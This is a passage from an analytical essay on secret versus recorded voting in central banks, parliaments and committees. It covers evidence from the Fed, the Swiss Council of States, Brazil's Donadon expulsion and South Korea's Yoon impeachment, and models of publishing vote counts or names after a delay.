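| US Federal Reserve | By name | Minutes after three weeks, transcripts after five years |
| Bank of England | By name | Minutes, and transcripts of the prepared statements after eight years |
| European Central Bank | Not published | Summary accounts since 2015, without names |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | Count only, since July 2025 | Minutes without names |

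The Fed's practice may soon change. Kevin Warsh, whose 2014 review shaped the Bank of England's policy on transcripts, now chairs the Fed. At his first press conference, he announced a review of how the Fed works (Federal Reserve, *Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference*, 2026). American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'* reports that the review covers the minutes and transcripts, and that recommendations are due by the end of 2026. The Fed has already cut its post-meeting statement from the usual 300 to 400 words to about 130, but American Banker's *Talk less, smile more* notes that the statement still includes the vote. Warsh has also stopped giving forward guidance, meaning hints about future rates (Rugaber, *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s decision to drop forward guidance*, 2026). Without those hints, outsiders have more reason to study how the other members vote.

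Committees that publish how each member voted can still differ in how often members dissent. The Fed and the Bank of England both publish individual votes, but Meade reports an average dissent rate of 17% at the Bank of England in the years after mid-1998, more than twice the Fed's. Members of the Fed's committee under Greenspan were expected to support the chairman, while the Bank of England's committee has a much flatter hierarchy.

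The Reserve Bank of Australia chose to publish vote counts without names on the advice of an official review. According to the review, as quoted in The Adviser, naming voters might "stifle open and frank discussions" and expose them to lobbying, while the count alone would still show how close a decision had been. The review opposed attributing opinions to named members in the minutes for the same reason, so the bank's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Board Meeting* (2025) report only what "members" thought.

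The Reserve Bank of Australia first published a vote count in July 2025, when it voted 6–3 to keep its interest rate at 3.85% although most forecasters expected a cut. It gave only the numbers for and against, which do not show what the minority wanted. MNI's *RBA Review* (2025) reported that all three dissenters had wanted a cut of a quarter of a percentage point. The bank made that cut at its next meeting, in August.

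In March 2026, the RBA's board voted 5–4 to raise rates to 4.1%, the second rise in a row according to Trading Economics' *RBA Defers Rate Cut as Inflation Outlook Unclear*. The review had suggested that a close vote to change rates means the bank is nearer the end of a series of changes than the beginning. By that rule, the bank was more than halfway through its rises, although it had started them only one meeting earlier.

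People still guess how members voted, even though the names are left out. After the July vote, a bank's commentary reposted by Action Forex said the board's three official members (the governor, her deputy and the head of the Treasury) were unlikely to have voted together against all six outside members. Such guesses can mislead, but they show that publishing only the count gives members some protection from lobbyists and less from people who already know their views.

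### What outsiders learn from a split vote

Petra Gerlach-Kristen studied in 2004 whether the Bank of England's voting record helps to predict its later decisions. She took the average of the interest rates that members voted for and subtracted the rate the committee chose. If the minority wanted a lower rate, the result is negative. Australia's vote of July 2025 can illustrate the calculation, with six votes for 3.85% and three for 3.60%:

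(6 × 3.85 + 3 × 3.60) / 9 − 3.85 = −0.08

Gerlach-Kristen found that this gap helped predict the next rate changes. The committee tended to move in the direction the minority had wanted. Dissenters may notice a change in the economy slightly earlier than their colleagues, or need less evidence to act. Horvath (2012), which extends the question to the Fed, notes that researchers have since tested the votes of other European central banks that target inflation.

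The calculation doesn't use names, so a bank can give outsiders this signal by publishing only the vote count and the rate the minority preferred. Names would add information if some members' dissents were better predictors than others'.

Votes can predict policy only if members vote for the rate they want. At the Fed they often do not, so outsiders may learn more from the minutes. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, tested this with an index that estimates disagreement from the wording of the minutes. They used the index alongside 123 public data series to forecast American economic growth over the following year, for 70 quarters from late 2008 to early 2026. The index reduced the forecasting error by 4.1%, and by 5.6% in the middle of the range of possible outcomes. The committee's published growth projections and its official assessment of risks did not improve the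 forecasts. When the minutes showed more disagreement than the vote, growth tended to be higher than the public data suggested.

The improvement is modest, and it did not appear with a second measure of disagreement, based on how the minutes describe the risks. Investors seem to make little use of the information, since an unexpected rise in the index barely moves the yield on two-year government bonds. Ortiz and Rodrigo fixed their main tests before making any forecasts, which makes it less likely that they found the result by trying many versions.

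They also found that recorded disagreement halved after the Fed agreed in 1993 to release its transcripts, but they could detect no change in what a given amount of disagreement indicated about future growth. That is somewhat reassuring about the disagreements members still voiced, though it can't show what we could have learned from the missing ones.

Until March 2002, the Fed published members' votes only after the following meeting, too late for anyone to use them to predict that meeting's decision. It now reports votes on the day they are cast.

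### Buiter, Issing and the national governors

The European Central Bank's refusal to publish votes caused a dispute in 1999, its first year of setting interest rates. In *Alice in Euroland*, Willem Buiter, then a member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, argued that the new bank should publish its minutes and each member's votes so that the public could hold members individually accountable. Otmar Issing, the European bank's chief economist, replied in an article subtitled *Willem in Euroland*. Most members of the bank's rate-setting council are heads of national central banks. Issing feared that if their votes were public, governments and newspapers would press them to serve their own countries and judge them by whether they did. He wanted the public to hold the council responsible as a whole.

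The evidence on voting records supports Buiter's position, because it shows that published votes can help outsiders predict future policy. Hansen and colleagues' finding that members prepared more for a public record also gives it slight support. But the Bank of England's experience cannot resolve Issing's main objection, because the Bank's committee members do not represent regions with different economic interests.

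The Fed's regional presidents are a closer comparison, and the evidence about them supports Issing. Iaryczower and colleagues found that while members thought their discussions were secret, the gap between district and national unemployment had no statistically significant effect on the interest rates that presidents recommended. It did have a significant effect once members knew that the public would read the transcripts. In the later years, a typical president would have recommended an interest rate 0.14 percentage points above the one the committee adopted if district unemployment was three points below the national rate, and 0.14 points below the adopted rate if district unemployment was a little over three points above the national rate.

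Presidents may have been trying to please people in their districts or using local figures to show the public that they had done their research. Either way, publicity made a member's district matter more. In the model's simulations, larger differences between regions led to more mistakes when the debate was public but had no effect when it was closed.

Policymakers are probably under more pressure to favour their home country in the euro area than their home region at the Fed. National authorities choose the head of a national central bank and can decide whether to reappoint them, whereas the directors of a regional Reserve Bank choose its president, subject to approval by the Fed's governors in Washington. Gersbach and Hahn base their warning about monetary unions on the same concern.

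Issing's argument assumes that governments cannot learn how members voted in some other way. If members talk about each other's votes, governments will learn how they voted even though the public does not, and secrecy will have the same weakness as in Dal Bó's case where the briber has a spy on the committee.

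## What changed when legislatures switched between secret and recorded votes?

Issing feared that governments would use published votes to check whether their central bankers had voted in their own country's interest. In a parliament, that kind of pressure is built in. Voters elect members to represent them, while parties choose the candidates, help pay for their campaigns and expect loyalty in return. When votes are published, both voters and parties can see how each member voted, and they may want different things.

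The questions legislators vote on also often have no correct answer. Whether to raise a tax, for example, depends on whose interests should count as well as on the facts, so evidence from parliaments mostly shows whose wishes legislators followed. Votes on expelling a member or impeaching a president are partial exceptions, because they resemble a jury's verdict.

Publishing votes can reduce voters' influence over a member relative to her party's, even if it makes voters more likely to learn how she voted. Suppose a member's party supports a bill that her district opposes. She loses 10 points if party leaders find out that she voted against them, and the same if her voters do. If each side has a one-in-five chance of finding out, her expected loss is 2 points whichever side she opposes, so she can follow her own judgement. Now parliament publishes a list showing how each member voted. Party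 staff always read it, but her voters have only a 30% chance of hearing about it. Her expected loss is now 10 points if she opposes the party and 3 if she opposes her voters, so she votes with the party.

### Who read the Swiss voting lists?

The Council of States, the upper house of the Swiss parliament, voted by show of hands and resisted recorded votes for years. Opponents warned that party leaders would put more pressure on members and spoil the council's habit of working across party lines. In November 2012 the 46-member council rejected electronic voting by 25 to 20. A few days later an organisation that was filming the votes discovered a counting error. According to the official result, a bill on snakeskin imports had failed by 19 to 18, but the film showed a majority in favour. After heavy press coverage the council changed its mind, and in March 2014 it began to publish how each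 member voted in final votes on bills.

The earlier votes had been public but very hard to look up. Parliament had posted videos of them online since 2006, but the camera moved quickly and the picture was poor. Benesch, Bütler and Hofer (2018), in *Transparency in parliamentary voting*, used those videos to reconstruct how members had voted before the reform. They could see 86% of the individual votes, worked out another 11% from the published totals, and could not recover the remaining 3%. Their study therefore measures what happened when public votes became easy to look up.

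The lower house, which had published all its votes since 2007, served as the comparison. Both houses hold their final votes on identical texts, nearly always on the same day, so differences between bills cannot explain a change in only one house. The data cover 298 final votes from 2011 to 2015, or about 68,000 individual decisions. Members counted as breaking with their party if they voted against the position most of its lower-house members took.

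| Members of the Council of States | Change in votes against the party, relative to the lower house |
|---|---|
| All members | −1.9 percentage points |
| All members, counting the closely watched session of winter 2012 as public | −2.9 points |
| Members standing again in 2015 | −2.7 points |
| Members retiring in 2015 | +0.6 points (not significant) |

Members had broken with their party in about 10% of votes before the reform, so the overall fall is about a fifth of that rate. In a chamber of 46, that is roughly one more member voting with their party each time. The estimate is 1.7 times its standard error, which is weak evidence by itself. The contrast with retiring members makes it more convincing, because a party has little influence over members who are leaving.

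Benesch and colleagues found signs that the extra loyalty wasn't what voters wanted. Members with safe seats moved towards their party by 2.5 points more than those who had needed a second round of voting to win. After the reform, a canton's two members voted alike 22.6 percentage points less often when their parties disagreed about a bill. Members apparently gave up some cooperation on behalf of their canton to vote with their party.

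Interviews in the 2016 version of *Transparency in Parliamentary Voting* help explain why parties gained more than voters. Party secretaries said that watching the videos regularly had been too much work. One party had tried to appoint a member to monitor the others, but failed because such surveillance went against the council's culture. After the reform, parties could read the lists instead. Voters still depended on journalists, and a search of newspapers from 2014 and 2015 found only four articles about how individual members of the upper house had voted.

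The study provides little evidence about whether Switzerland got better or worse laws. Only about 1% of bills fail in the final vote, so one more loyal member almost never changes the result. Party loyalty may also be good for voters in some cases, such as when a member had been following personal convictions that neither the party nor the canton shared. The new system also displayed each vote on a board in the chamber, so some members may have been reacting to their colleagues. A check based on where members sat suggests this mattered little.

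Open voting may increase parties' influence over legislators first and voters' influence only later. Benesch and colleagues mention the U.S. House of Representatives, which began to elect its Speaker by open vote in the 19th century. Party leaders supported the change, and at first it increased their hold over members. Later, regional newspapers began to press representatives to consider their own region's interests as well.

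### Were villagers afraid to raise their hands?

Since 1999, hundreds of Swiss municipalities have voted on whether to merge with others. Some vote by a show of hands in an assembly, where neighbours are the main audience, and others by secret ballot. Cantonal or local rules fix the method in advance. El-Wakil and Strebel (2022), in *Participatory processes and their outcomes*, compared 416 assembly votes with 984 secret ballots. Most decisions under both methods favoured merging.

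Majorities were larger in assemblies, where the winning side got an average of about 82% of the vote by show of hands, compared with 73% in secret ballots. Adjusting for differences between the municipalities, such as size and tax rates, reduces the gap from 9 percentage points to 5.7. In 55 municipalities, citizens voted on the same merger twice, first in an assembly and then by secret ballot. In 53 of them, the majority in the assembly was at least as large as the majority in the secret ballot.

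It would be easy to conclude that people were afraid to disagree in front of their neighbours. In an earlier abstract, Strebel and el-Wakil, in *The Effect of Open Voting on Local Democracy*, leaned towards that view and advised against open voting on divisive questions. The published article puts more weight on who turned up. About 40% of voters attended the assemblies, while 63% took part in the secret ballots. Each additional 10 points of turnout goes with a majority about 3.2 points smaller, so the gap in turnout could account for

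(63 − 40) × 0.32 = 7.4 points

Once the analysis accounts for turnout, voters in assemblies are slightly less united than voters at the ballot box. El-Wakil and Strebel conclude that many opponents stayed at home, and that this mattered more than pressure inside the hall.

Open voting may still have affected the results. An evening meeting takes more time than a postal ballot, which discourages people with young children or late shifts, whatever they think of the merger. But some opponents may have stayed away because they would have had to raise a hand in front of an employer, and adjusting for turnout would hide that effect. The study also cannot show which method led to wiser mergers, since a large majority can approve a bad one.

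A parliament is less prone to this problem because its membership is fixed, but members can still skip votes, as deputies in Brazil and South Korea did.

### Publishing what legislators say

The Communist leadership is the audience that matters most to Vietnamese legislators. Central and local authorities decide who may stand for the National Assembly and can put candidates in easy or difficult districts. In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) tested how publicity affects legislators under these conditions. They randomly chose 144 delegates, and VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper, gave each of them a web page. During the mid-2010 session, the pages carried transcripts of the delegates' remarks and scorecards of how often they questioned ministers and criticised the government. A comparison group of 318 delegates had no such pages. The experiment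 publicised participation rather than votes because the assembly does not reveal how individual delegates vote on bills.

On average, the pages had no significant effect on how many questions delegates asked or how critical they were. But few people in most provinces could read them. When Malesky and colleagues took internet access into account, they estimated the effect on the number of questions as

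0.27 − 0.18 × (internet subscriptions per 100 people)

In an average province, with about 1.3 subscriptions per 100 people, the effect was close to zero. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, with about eight per 100, delegates with a page asked roughly one fewer question than they otherwise would have, and the share of their questions that were critical fell by about 12 percentage points. They spoke more often in debates on draft laws, where they were less likely to embarrass a minister.

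Random assignment supports the average result but not the link with internet access. Delegates from big cities may differ in other ways that affect how they react to publicity, and only the two largest cities had such high access. The estimated effect of each additional subscription was also less than half as large when Malesky and colleagues measured change from a delegate's average over five earlier sessions instead of from the previous session alone. In a reply, *Sunshine works*, James Anderson of the World Bank disputed their negative reading of the experiment.

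The pages may also have damaged delegates' careers. Delegates with a page were 9.5 percentage points less likely to be candidates again in 2011, when about 36% of all delegates stood for another term, but this result is significant only at the 10% level. Voters showed no sign of having reacted to the pages, so the difference was probably due to the authorities who pick the candidates. If the estimate is right, publicity gave delegates good reason to be quiet. The experiment did not measure whether quieter delegates led to worse policies, though ministers presumably heard less about what was going wrong.

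During the same session, delegates refused to approve a $56 billion high-speed railway that the prime minister wanted. About 42% voted against it, 38% voted for it and 20% abstained. It was the first time the assembly had rejected a proposal from the prime minister or the president. The public could not see how each delegate voted. This may have made it easier to defy the government, although party leaders may have had other ways to find out.

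American state legislators face competitive elections, and opening their meetings to the public seems to have had much less effect. During the 20th century the states passed "sunshine laws" that required public bodies to meet in the open. Several legislatures later exempted themselves, arguing that politicians can't make deals in public. Harden and Kirkland (2020), in *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?*, used the dates of these laws and exemptions to test that argument. They found that open meetings made virtually no difference to the number of bills passed, party polarisation, party loyalty or whether budgets were late.

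In their supporting information, Harden and Kirkland check how much their finding of no effect rules out by calculating the largest harm that would still fit their results. For the average legislature, where members introduce 2,147 bills a year, it is 107 fewer new laws. Party loyalty could have risen by up to 4 percentage points. They are less certain about budgets, because the data can't rule out a moderately large effect on how sharply spending changes from year to year. Their evidence on party loyalty is also limited. Those records begin in 1995, when nearly all the laws were already in force, so the evidence depends on legislatures that changed their exemptions later.

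The laws opened meetings, but most state legislatures already recorded their final votes on bills by name, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a legislature made those votes secret. Legislators may also have moved their bargaining into private conversations that no sunshine law covers, as some Federal Reserve governors seem to have done. That would explain why compromise survived, but it would also mean the public learned less than intended. *The Illusion of Accountability*, a later book by Kirkland and Harden, reports that open meetings did not change legislators' behaviour but were associated with a larger system of organised interest groups. Policy was no closer to public opinion in states with open meetings than in states without them, according to the University of Notre Dame, where Harden works.

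### A convicted deputy keeps his seat

In Brazil, the same legislature judged the same man twice, once in secret and once in public. The Supreme Court had sentenced Natan Donadon, a member of the Chamber of Deputies, to more than 13 years in prison for embezzlement and conspiracy. He began his sentence in June 2013 but remained a deputy, because the constitution left it to the chamber to expel him by secret ballot. Expulsion needed 257 votes, a majority of all 513 deputies. The news site Congresso em Foco published both results:

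| | 28 August 2013, secret vote | 12 February 2014, open vote |
|---|---|---|
| For expulsion | 233 | 467 |
| Against | 131 | 0 |
| Abstained | 41 | 1 |
| Formally refused to take part | 4 | 0 |
| Absent | 104 | 44 |

The secret vote to expel Donadon fell 24 votes short, and he went back to prison still a deputy. The official record, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária de 28/08/2013* (2013), shows one deputy after another declaring support for expulsion while the ballot was open. One asked his colleagues to stop announcing their votes. Nobody could check these declarations against the ballots, and the result shows that many deputies who had kept silent, or perhaps some who had spoken, did not vote to expel him.

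Some deputies may have been thinking of themselves or their friends. The Supreme Court had recently convicted several other deputies in a vote-buying scandal, and those deputies could expect to face the same procedure. Deputies could also help Donadon without voting for him, because an absence counted the same as a no. Congresso em Foco found that 50 deputies had registered as present but had not voted, including 11 of the 78 present from the governing Workers' Party. Journalists could identify these deputies because the attendance list was public, even though the ballot was secret.

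The chamber suspended Donadon the next day and called in his substitute. Its president, Henrique Eduardo Alves, announced that he would hold no more secret votes on whether convicted members should keep their seats. On 3 September the deputies voted 452 to 0, in a recorded vote, to abolish all secret voting in Congress. The Senate narrowed the proposal, and the constitutional amendment that took effect in November 2013 ended secrecy for expulsions and votes to override a presidential veto, but kept it for some other decisions, such as confirming senior officials.

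Not one deputy voted for Donadon in the open vote of February 2014. Openness is the most obvious reason, but the two votes also differed in other ways. The first was about his criminal conviction, and the second was about a separate charge of breaching parliamentary standards. By then the first result had caused months of public anger. In August Alves had ruled that parties could not tell their members how to vote, but in February one party after another did, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária de 12/02/2014* (2014). Some of the 131 deputies who opposed expulsion in August may have changed their minds sincerely, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

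Other Brazilian cases show that neither rule determines the outcome. The Senate expelled Demóstenes Torres by 56 to 19 in a secret vote in 2012. The Chamber of Deputies expelled its former president, Eduardo Cunha, by 450 to 10 in an open vote in 2016, as Brasil de Fato recounts. But in an open vote in December 2025, only 227 deputies voted to expel Carla Zambelli, another deputy with a criminal conviction, fewer than in the secret vote on Donadon. Open voting makes deputies answer to their supporters, and some supporters want a convicted politician to stay. Zambelli had strong support on the political right, while Donadon had hardly any followers outside the chamber.

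In September 2025, deputies tried to bring secrecy back for a related decision. They approved a constitutional amendment that would have required the Supreme Court to get permission from a deputy's or senator's own chamber before prosecuting them. Supporters presented it as protection against an overreaching court. A clause making the permission vote secret initially failed, with 296 of the 308 votes it needed, but the deputies restored it the next day by 314 to 168. Their votes on the clause were public, so voters knew who was responsible. Large protests followed, some deputies apologised for their votes, and a Senate committee unanimously rejected the whole amendment a week after the deputies passed it.

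The chamber later judged its secret vote of 2013 to be a mistake. The case supports Mill's worry about how people vote in secret. It is weaker evidence about votes on ordinary laws, where deputies have no personal interest in how strictly the chamber treats its own members.

### When walking out gives the vote away

In South Korea, secrecy mainly protected legislators from their party. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and parliament overturned it within hours. The opposition then moved to impeach him, which required 200 of 300 votes in a secret ballot. Opposition parties and their allies had 192 seats, so they needed at least eight votes from Yoon's People Power Party, which held the other 108 seats and opposed the motion.

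The party's leaders could see which members went into the voting booths, but not how they voted. On 7 December nearly all the party's members left the chamber before the impeachment ballot. Only three took part, which brought the total to 195 votes, and the speaker declared the motion invalid without counting the ballots. Anyone who stayed came under suspicion of supporting impeachment, although one of the three said he had voted against it.

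The walkout may have prevented defections like those in another ballot earlier that evening. Parliament voted in secret on whether to override Yoon's veto of an investigation into his wife, and all 300 members took part. The result was 198 to 102, two votes short of the required two thirds. Since the party had 108 members, at least six of them must have voted for the investigation against its wishes. Six defections would not have been enough to impeach Yoon either, but the party's leaders evidently did not want to risk more on the impeachment vote.

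A week later the party still opposed impeachment but allowed its members to vote. The motion passed with 204 votes in favour, 85 against, 3 abstentions and 8 invalid ballots. At least 12 members of Yoon's party must have voted for it, but only seven had said publicly that they would. At least five others used the secret ballot to vote against the party line without admitting it.

The second attempt also succeeded for reasons other than secrecy. During the week, protests had grown, more had come out about the night of martial law, and Yoon had defended his actions in a defiant speech. Some members might have voted for impeachment openly by then, as the seven were willing to do. The same motion was never put to a recorded vote, so nobody can say how many would have stayed loyal if their names had been published.

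This case offers an outside check on a legislature's decision, which is rare. In April 2025 all eight judges of the Constitutional Court found that Yoon had seriously violated the constitution and removed him from office. By that standard, the secret ballot of 14 December led to the right result and the walkout delayed it by a week. However, the judges ruled on the law, and a legislator could reasonably have opposed impeachment on political grounds.

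When a motion needs a fixed share of all members, as in both the South Korean and Brazilian votes, staying away has the same effect as voting no. Party leaders can therefore defeat the motion by keeping their members out of the room, even if they can't see how anyone votes. To pass it, they need their members inside, where each can secretly vote as he or she likes. If South Korea had required two thirds of the votes cast, with no minimum attendance, the walkout on 7 December would have let the opposition impeach Yoon on its own.

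## Can a committee publish part of its vote and keep the benefits of secrecy?

When South Korea's parliament impeached Yoon, the totals showed that at least 12 members of his party had defected, but not which ones. Many committees also want to tell outsiders about a vote while giving members some protection. A committee can publish the count without names, release the names later, or give reasons without saying whose they are. It can also name the voters and withhold some other fact about them.

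### What a count gives away

If nine members vote 6–3 and outsiders know only the tally, the probability that any given member voted no is one third. After an 8–1 vote, it is one ninth. A 9–0 vote reveals how everyone voted.

Outsiders usually know more than this. For example, eight of the members might each vote no on 20% of questions, while the ninth, who is known for her caution, votes no on 80%. If the count shows three No votes, it gives her very little protection, because the probability that she cast one of them is 89%, compared with 26% for each of her colleagues.

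Counts are even more revealing when some votes weigh more than others, as they do at shareholder meetings. If three shareholders hold 3.5, 2 and 1 votes and the result is 4.5 to 2, the shareholder with 2 votes was alone on the losing side. In *B-Privacy*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025) studied 3,844 votes in online organisations whose members vote in proportion to the digital tokens they own. They found that exact totals would often reveal individual choices even if the ballots were secret. They propose blurring the totals slightly while still reporting the right winner. Where it took at least five voters to change the result, blurring made bribery about four times as expensive on average. It helped much less where a few large holders dominated.

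Some committees may need to hide their vote totals. *Fear Not, Vote Truthfully* (2019) gives the example of a prize committee that announces its winners but not their scores, because the scores might expose the ballots. Cryptographers say that a voting system has "perfect ballot secrecy" if it reveals nothing beyond what the published result implies (*Secure Order Based Voting Using Distributed Tallying*, 2022). A system that publishes totals can meet that standard and still expose every vote, because a 9–0 result shows how all nine voters voted.

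### When a count beats both extremes

Publishing only the vote count reduces, but does not eliminate, the effect of a member's vote on what outsiders think of her. In the blame model of Name-Correa and Yildirim, an outsider resents every No vote and a project needs unanimous approval. If a committee of five publishes its count, one more No vote raises the probability that any given member voted no by 20 percentage points. The member who cast it therefore takes only a fifth of the blame it causes, and her colleagues take the rest. If the committee publishes only its decision, her No vote brings extra blame only when everyone else has voted yes.

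Name-Correa and Yildirim prove that publishing only the vote count is better than both other rules when members' fear of blame is moderate. The table uses their formulas to show the value to the organisation, measured as in the earlier promotion example, for a committee of five. Each member judges one aspect of a project, and scores are equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1.

| Cost of blame | Names published | Only the count published | Only the decision published |
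|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.042 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.048 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.041 |

The highest possible value is 0.067, and it would be 0.016 without blame. Publishing the vote count is the best of the three rules when the penalty for blame is between about 0.6 and 2.0.

A committee could do better still by choosing at random when to publish how each member voted. If the cost of blame is 1, it can reach the highest possible value by publishing the names for a random 22% of its votes and only the decision for the rest. Members would have to trust that the draw was fair, and the committee would have to resist calls to publish the names after a controversial decision.

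### When a count makes members vote worse

Gradwohl's *Voting in the limelight* (2018) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that publishing the vote count can lead to less accurate decisions than publishing either each member's vote or only the decision, although it can leave the members happier than either.

The committee members he describes want to hide their votes from outsiders, whichever way they voted. They don't fear blame for a particular vote. A board member, for example, may expect some shareholders to be angry with her however she votes.

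Publishing the vote count without names can tempt members to vote against their own evidence. If each of the model's two voters has evidence that is right 70% of the time and votes accordingly, they agree 58% of the time, and a 2–0 count then reveals how both voted. After a 1–1 count, outsiders can't tell who voted which way. A member who votes against her own evidence raises the chance of a split from 42% to 58%, so she may occasionally do it to protect her privacy. She has no such reason when names are public, because everyone sees her vote anyway, or when only the decision is public, because there is no count to obscure. Kellogg Insight gives Switzerland's Federal Council as an example of a body that announces only its decisions.

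The two models reach different conclusions because blame pushes every member in the same direction and a wish for privacy does not. In Name-Correa and Yildirim's committee, unanimity makes approval too hard, so a moderate push towards yes corrects this. In Gradwohl's, members vote well without a push, and obscuring the count only adds errors. His result applies mainly to small groups, because the count in a large group reveals almost nothing about any one member.

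### Releasing names later, or reasons without names

If a committee waits before publishing how each member voted, outsiders can meanwhile infer individual votes only from the decision or the vote count. The effect depends on the length of the delay.

Hiding votes until voting closes, as the FDA's panels do, prevents members from reacting to each other's votes. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (2026) proposes the same for Cardano, a blockchain network whose users delegate their voting power to representatives. Currently, everyone can see the representatives' votes as they come in, while representatives can still change them. Under the proposal, people could see who had voted but not how until representatives could no longer change their votes. The system would then publish the votes and the reasons for them. Representatives would still have to answer to their users, so the proposal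 wouldn't reduce outside pressure.

A delay of several years reduces that pressure but doesn't eliminate it. If a member values a reward 10% less for each year she has to wait, a good reputation is still worth 59% of its full value to her if it arrives five years late, and 43% if it arrives eight years late. This fits what happened at the Federal Reserve, where members changed how they spoke even though nobody would read the transcripts for five years. A delay is more useful against people who have to act quickly, such as a lobbyist who wants to punish a vote before the next meeting. It can also allow time for the results of a decision to appear, as Prat recommended.

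Publishing reasons without names lets outsiders check the committee's arguments against the evidence. It also keeps members from earning credit for particular remarks, so they have less reason to show off or to defend positions they no longer believe in, but also less reason to prepare. Anonymity fails when only one member could have made the argument. If a drug panel has a single statistician, readers can tell who raised the flaws in the statistical analysis. If the vote was 8–1 and those flaws are the only objection, readers also know how the statistician voted.

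### Naming the experts but not their conflicts

Lukyanov and Salakhov study a panel that hides its experts' conflicts of interest instead of their votes. Each expert reports under her own name. An expert may lean one way because, for example, a drug company pays her. An auditor knows which way each expert leans but publishes only how many lean each way.

In the model, experts don't know their own ability, both answers are equally likely to be right, and the right one eventually becomes known. Each expert is equally likely to lean either way. The experts don't talk to each other, and they file sealed reports at the same time. An expert who reports against her leaning loses something, such as a sponsor's goodwill. The auditor releases information about the leanings only after all the reports are in.

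Outsiders who see the reports and the number of experts leaning each way know as much about the right answer as if they knew each expert's leaning. Take three experts whose evidence is right 75% of the time. Two lean towards approving a medicine and one towards rejecting it, and the reports are one for approval and two for rejection. There are two possibilities:

- The approval came from an expert who leans towards approval. Her report and that of the expert who leans towards rejection cancel out, which leaves one expert who recommended rejection against her leaning.
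- The approval came from the expert who leans towards rejection. All three then reported against their leanings, two for rejection and one for approval. One of the rejections cancels the approval, which again leaves one.

Either way, the probability that the medicine should be rejected is 75%, so it makes no difference which expert has which leaning. The result assumes that experts behave the same under both rules. It can also fail if one kind of conflict distorts reports more than the other.

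The rules differ in how much they encourage experts to follow their evidence. Lukyanov and Salakhov calculate how much an expert's reputation gains, on average, when she follows evidence that goes against her leaning. In a large panel where hardly anyone does this, publishing nothing about leanings makes the gain four times as large as publishing each expert's leaning does, and publishing how many lean each way makes it five times as large.

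The gain is smallest when leanings are public because outsiders expect a biased expert to say what suits her sponsor, whether or not she is competent, so a wrong report does little harm to her reputation. Hiding the leanings removes that excuse. Publishing the number of experts who lean each way adds a check on the whole panel. If seven experts lean towards approval and only six recommend it, at least one must have reported against her leaning, and outsiders reconsider every report as a result.

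The reputation an expert gains by following evidence against her leaning can be small. Suppose half the experts are right 90% of the time and the others 60%, and only one in ten follows her evidence when it goes against her leaning. On a scale from 0 to 100, following it raises her reputation by 0.4 points if leanings are public and 1.5 if they are hidden. If every expert followed the evidence, the gain would be 20 points under all three rules.

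The ratio also depends on the size of the panel. With three experts it is 1:4:2.3, and with 13, about the size of an FDA panel, it is 1:4:4.2. Publishing the number is better than publishing nothing only on panels of ten or more. For some values of the model's parameters, publishing the number is the only one of the three rules under which experts ever report against their leanings. Even then, a panel could settle into an equilibrium in which everyone reports her leaning.

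Lukyanov and Salakhov also consider the case where nobody ever learns the right answer. In a large panel, publishing the number then provides three quarters of the incentive that hiding the leanings provides when people do learn the answer. The other two rules provide almost no incentive when few experts report against their leanings.

The scheme fails if outsiders can find out members' leanings for themselves, as reporters did with the Vioxx panel in 2005. Lukyanov and Salakhov do not claim that any institution uses their rule today.

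### Letting members choose when to be named

Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026), in *Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions*, let each voter set the share of voters who must choose the same option as she does before her name appears. A voter who sets a threshold of 40% is named only if at least 40% of those voting choose her option.

In a test of the rule, 298 students at the University of California, Berkeley, voted on whether the university should let transgender women compete in women's sports. The students knew the totals would go to the university's chancellor. Four in five thought voting in favour was the more socially acceptable choice.

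| | Anonymous | Public | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 21.7% | 37.1% | 17.2% |
| Voted against, as a share of all students | 43.4% | 22.9% | 42.5% |
| In favour, as a share of those voting | 44.6% | 63.6% | 48.6% |
| Names published with votes | 0% | 62.9% | 33.3% |

Public voting reversed the majority compared with anonymous voting. Under the threshold rule, students voted much as they did anonymously, but a third of them had their names shown beside their votes. Those who voted against required more people to join them before being named, with a median threshold of 75%, compared with 45% for those in favour.

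A small committee would probably get less protection from this rule. In Berkeley, a student whose name had no vote beside it might have abstained. In a committee of nine where everyone must vote, a 6–3 result with five of the six Yes voters named leaves four unnamed members, three of whom voted No. The students were also voting on a question of values, so the experiment cannot show whether the rule would help experts get a fact right.

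### How the secret gets out

Members can undo the secrecy of a vote by revealing how they voted. Suppose a committee of nine publishes a 6–3 count, and four of the six Yes voters prove how they voted. Three of the remaining five must have voted no, so the probability that any one of them did rises from 33% to 60%. The last two Yes voters now have a stronger reason to prove their votes too, and once they do, everyone knows that the other three voted no. Claims without proof reveal less, because No voters can make them too. If eight members say they voted yes, at least two are lying, but observers can't tell which ones.

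The possibility of a leak can change a committee's decisions. Fehrler, one of the researchers behind the Zurich experiment, also worked on a model of committees whose secrets may get out. It predicts that such a committee will carry out projects exactly as often as an officially open one, and that its decisions will be no more valuable. It also predicts that the threat of leaks will make the committee reject a project whenever members have shared precise information, which favours the status quo. A laboratory test supported these predictions.

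When a committee has to hold its debates in public, members may move the real discussion to a private meeting beforehand, as some of the Fed's governors seem to have done. *Is Transparency To No Avail?* (Swank and Visser, 2013) models both this reaction and the public's demand for openness, which arises because citizens suspect that members behind closed doors are not serving their interests. The private meetings have no fixed procedure, so their outcome is harder to predict, but members must still be willing to vote for any deal at the official meeting. Swank and Visser conclude that openness does not make members more accountable in this case, though it might improve the decision.

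Committees that publish votes but keep the debate closed give their members less reason to meet beforehand. If members cannot see each other's votes, they can also break a private deal and deny it, as the skating judges could.

### What a verifiable secret ballot requires

A member who votes in secret has to trust whoever counts the votes. In autumn 2020, when the pandemic had moved meetings online, most promotion committees at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County voted by emailing their choices to a trusted person. That person knew how everyone had voted, and nobody else could check the total.

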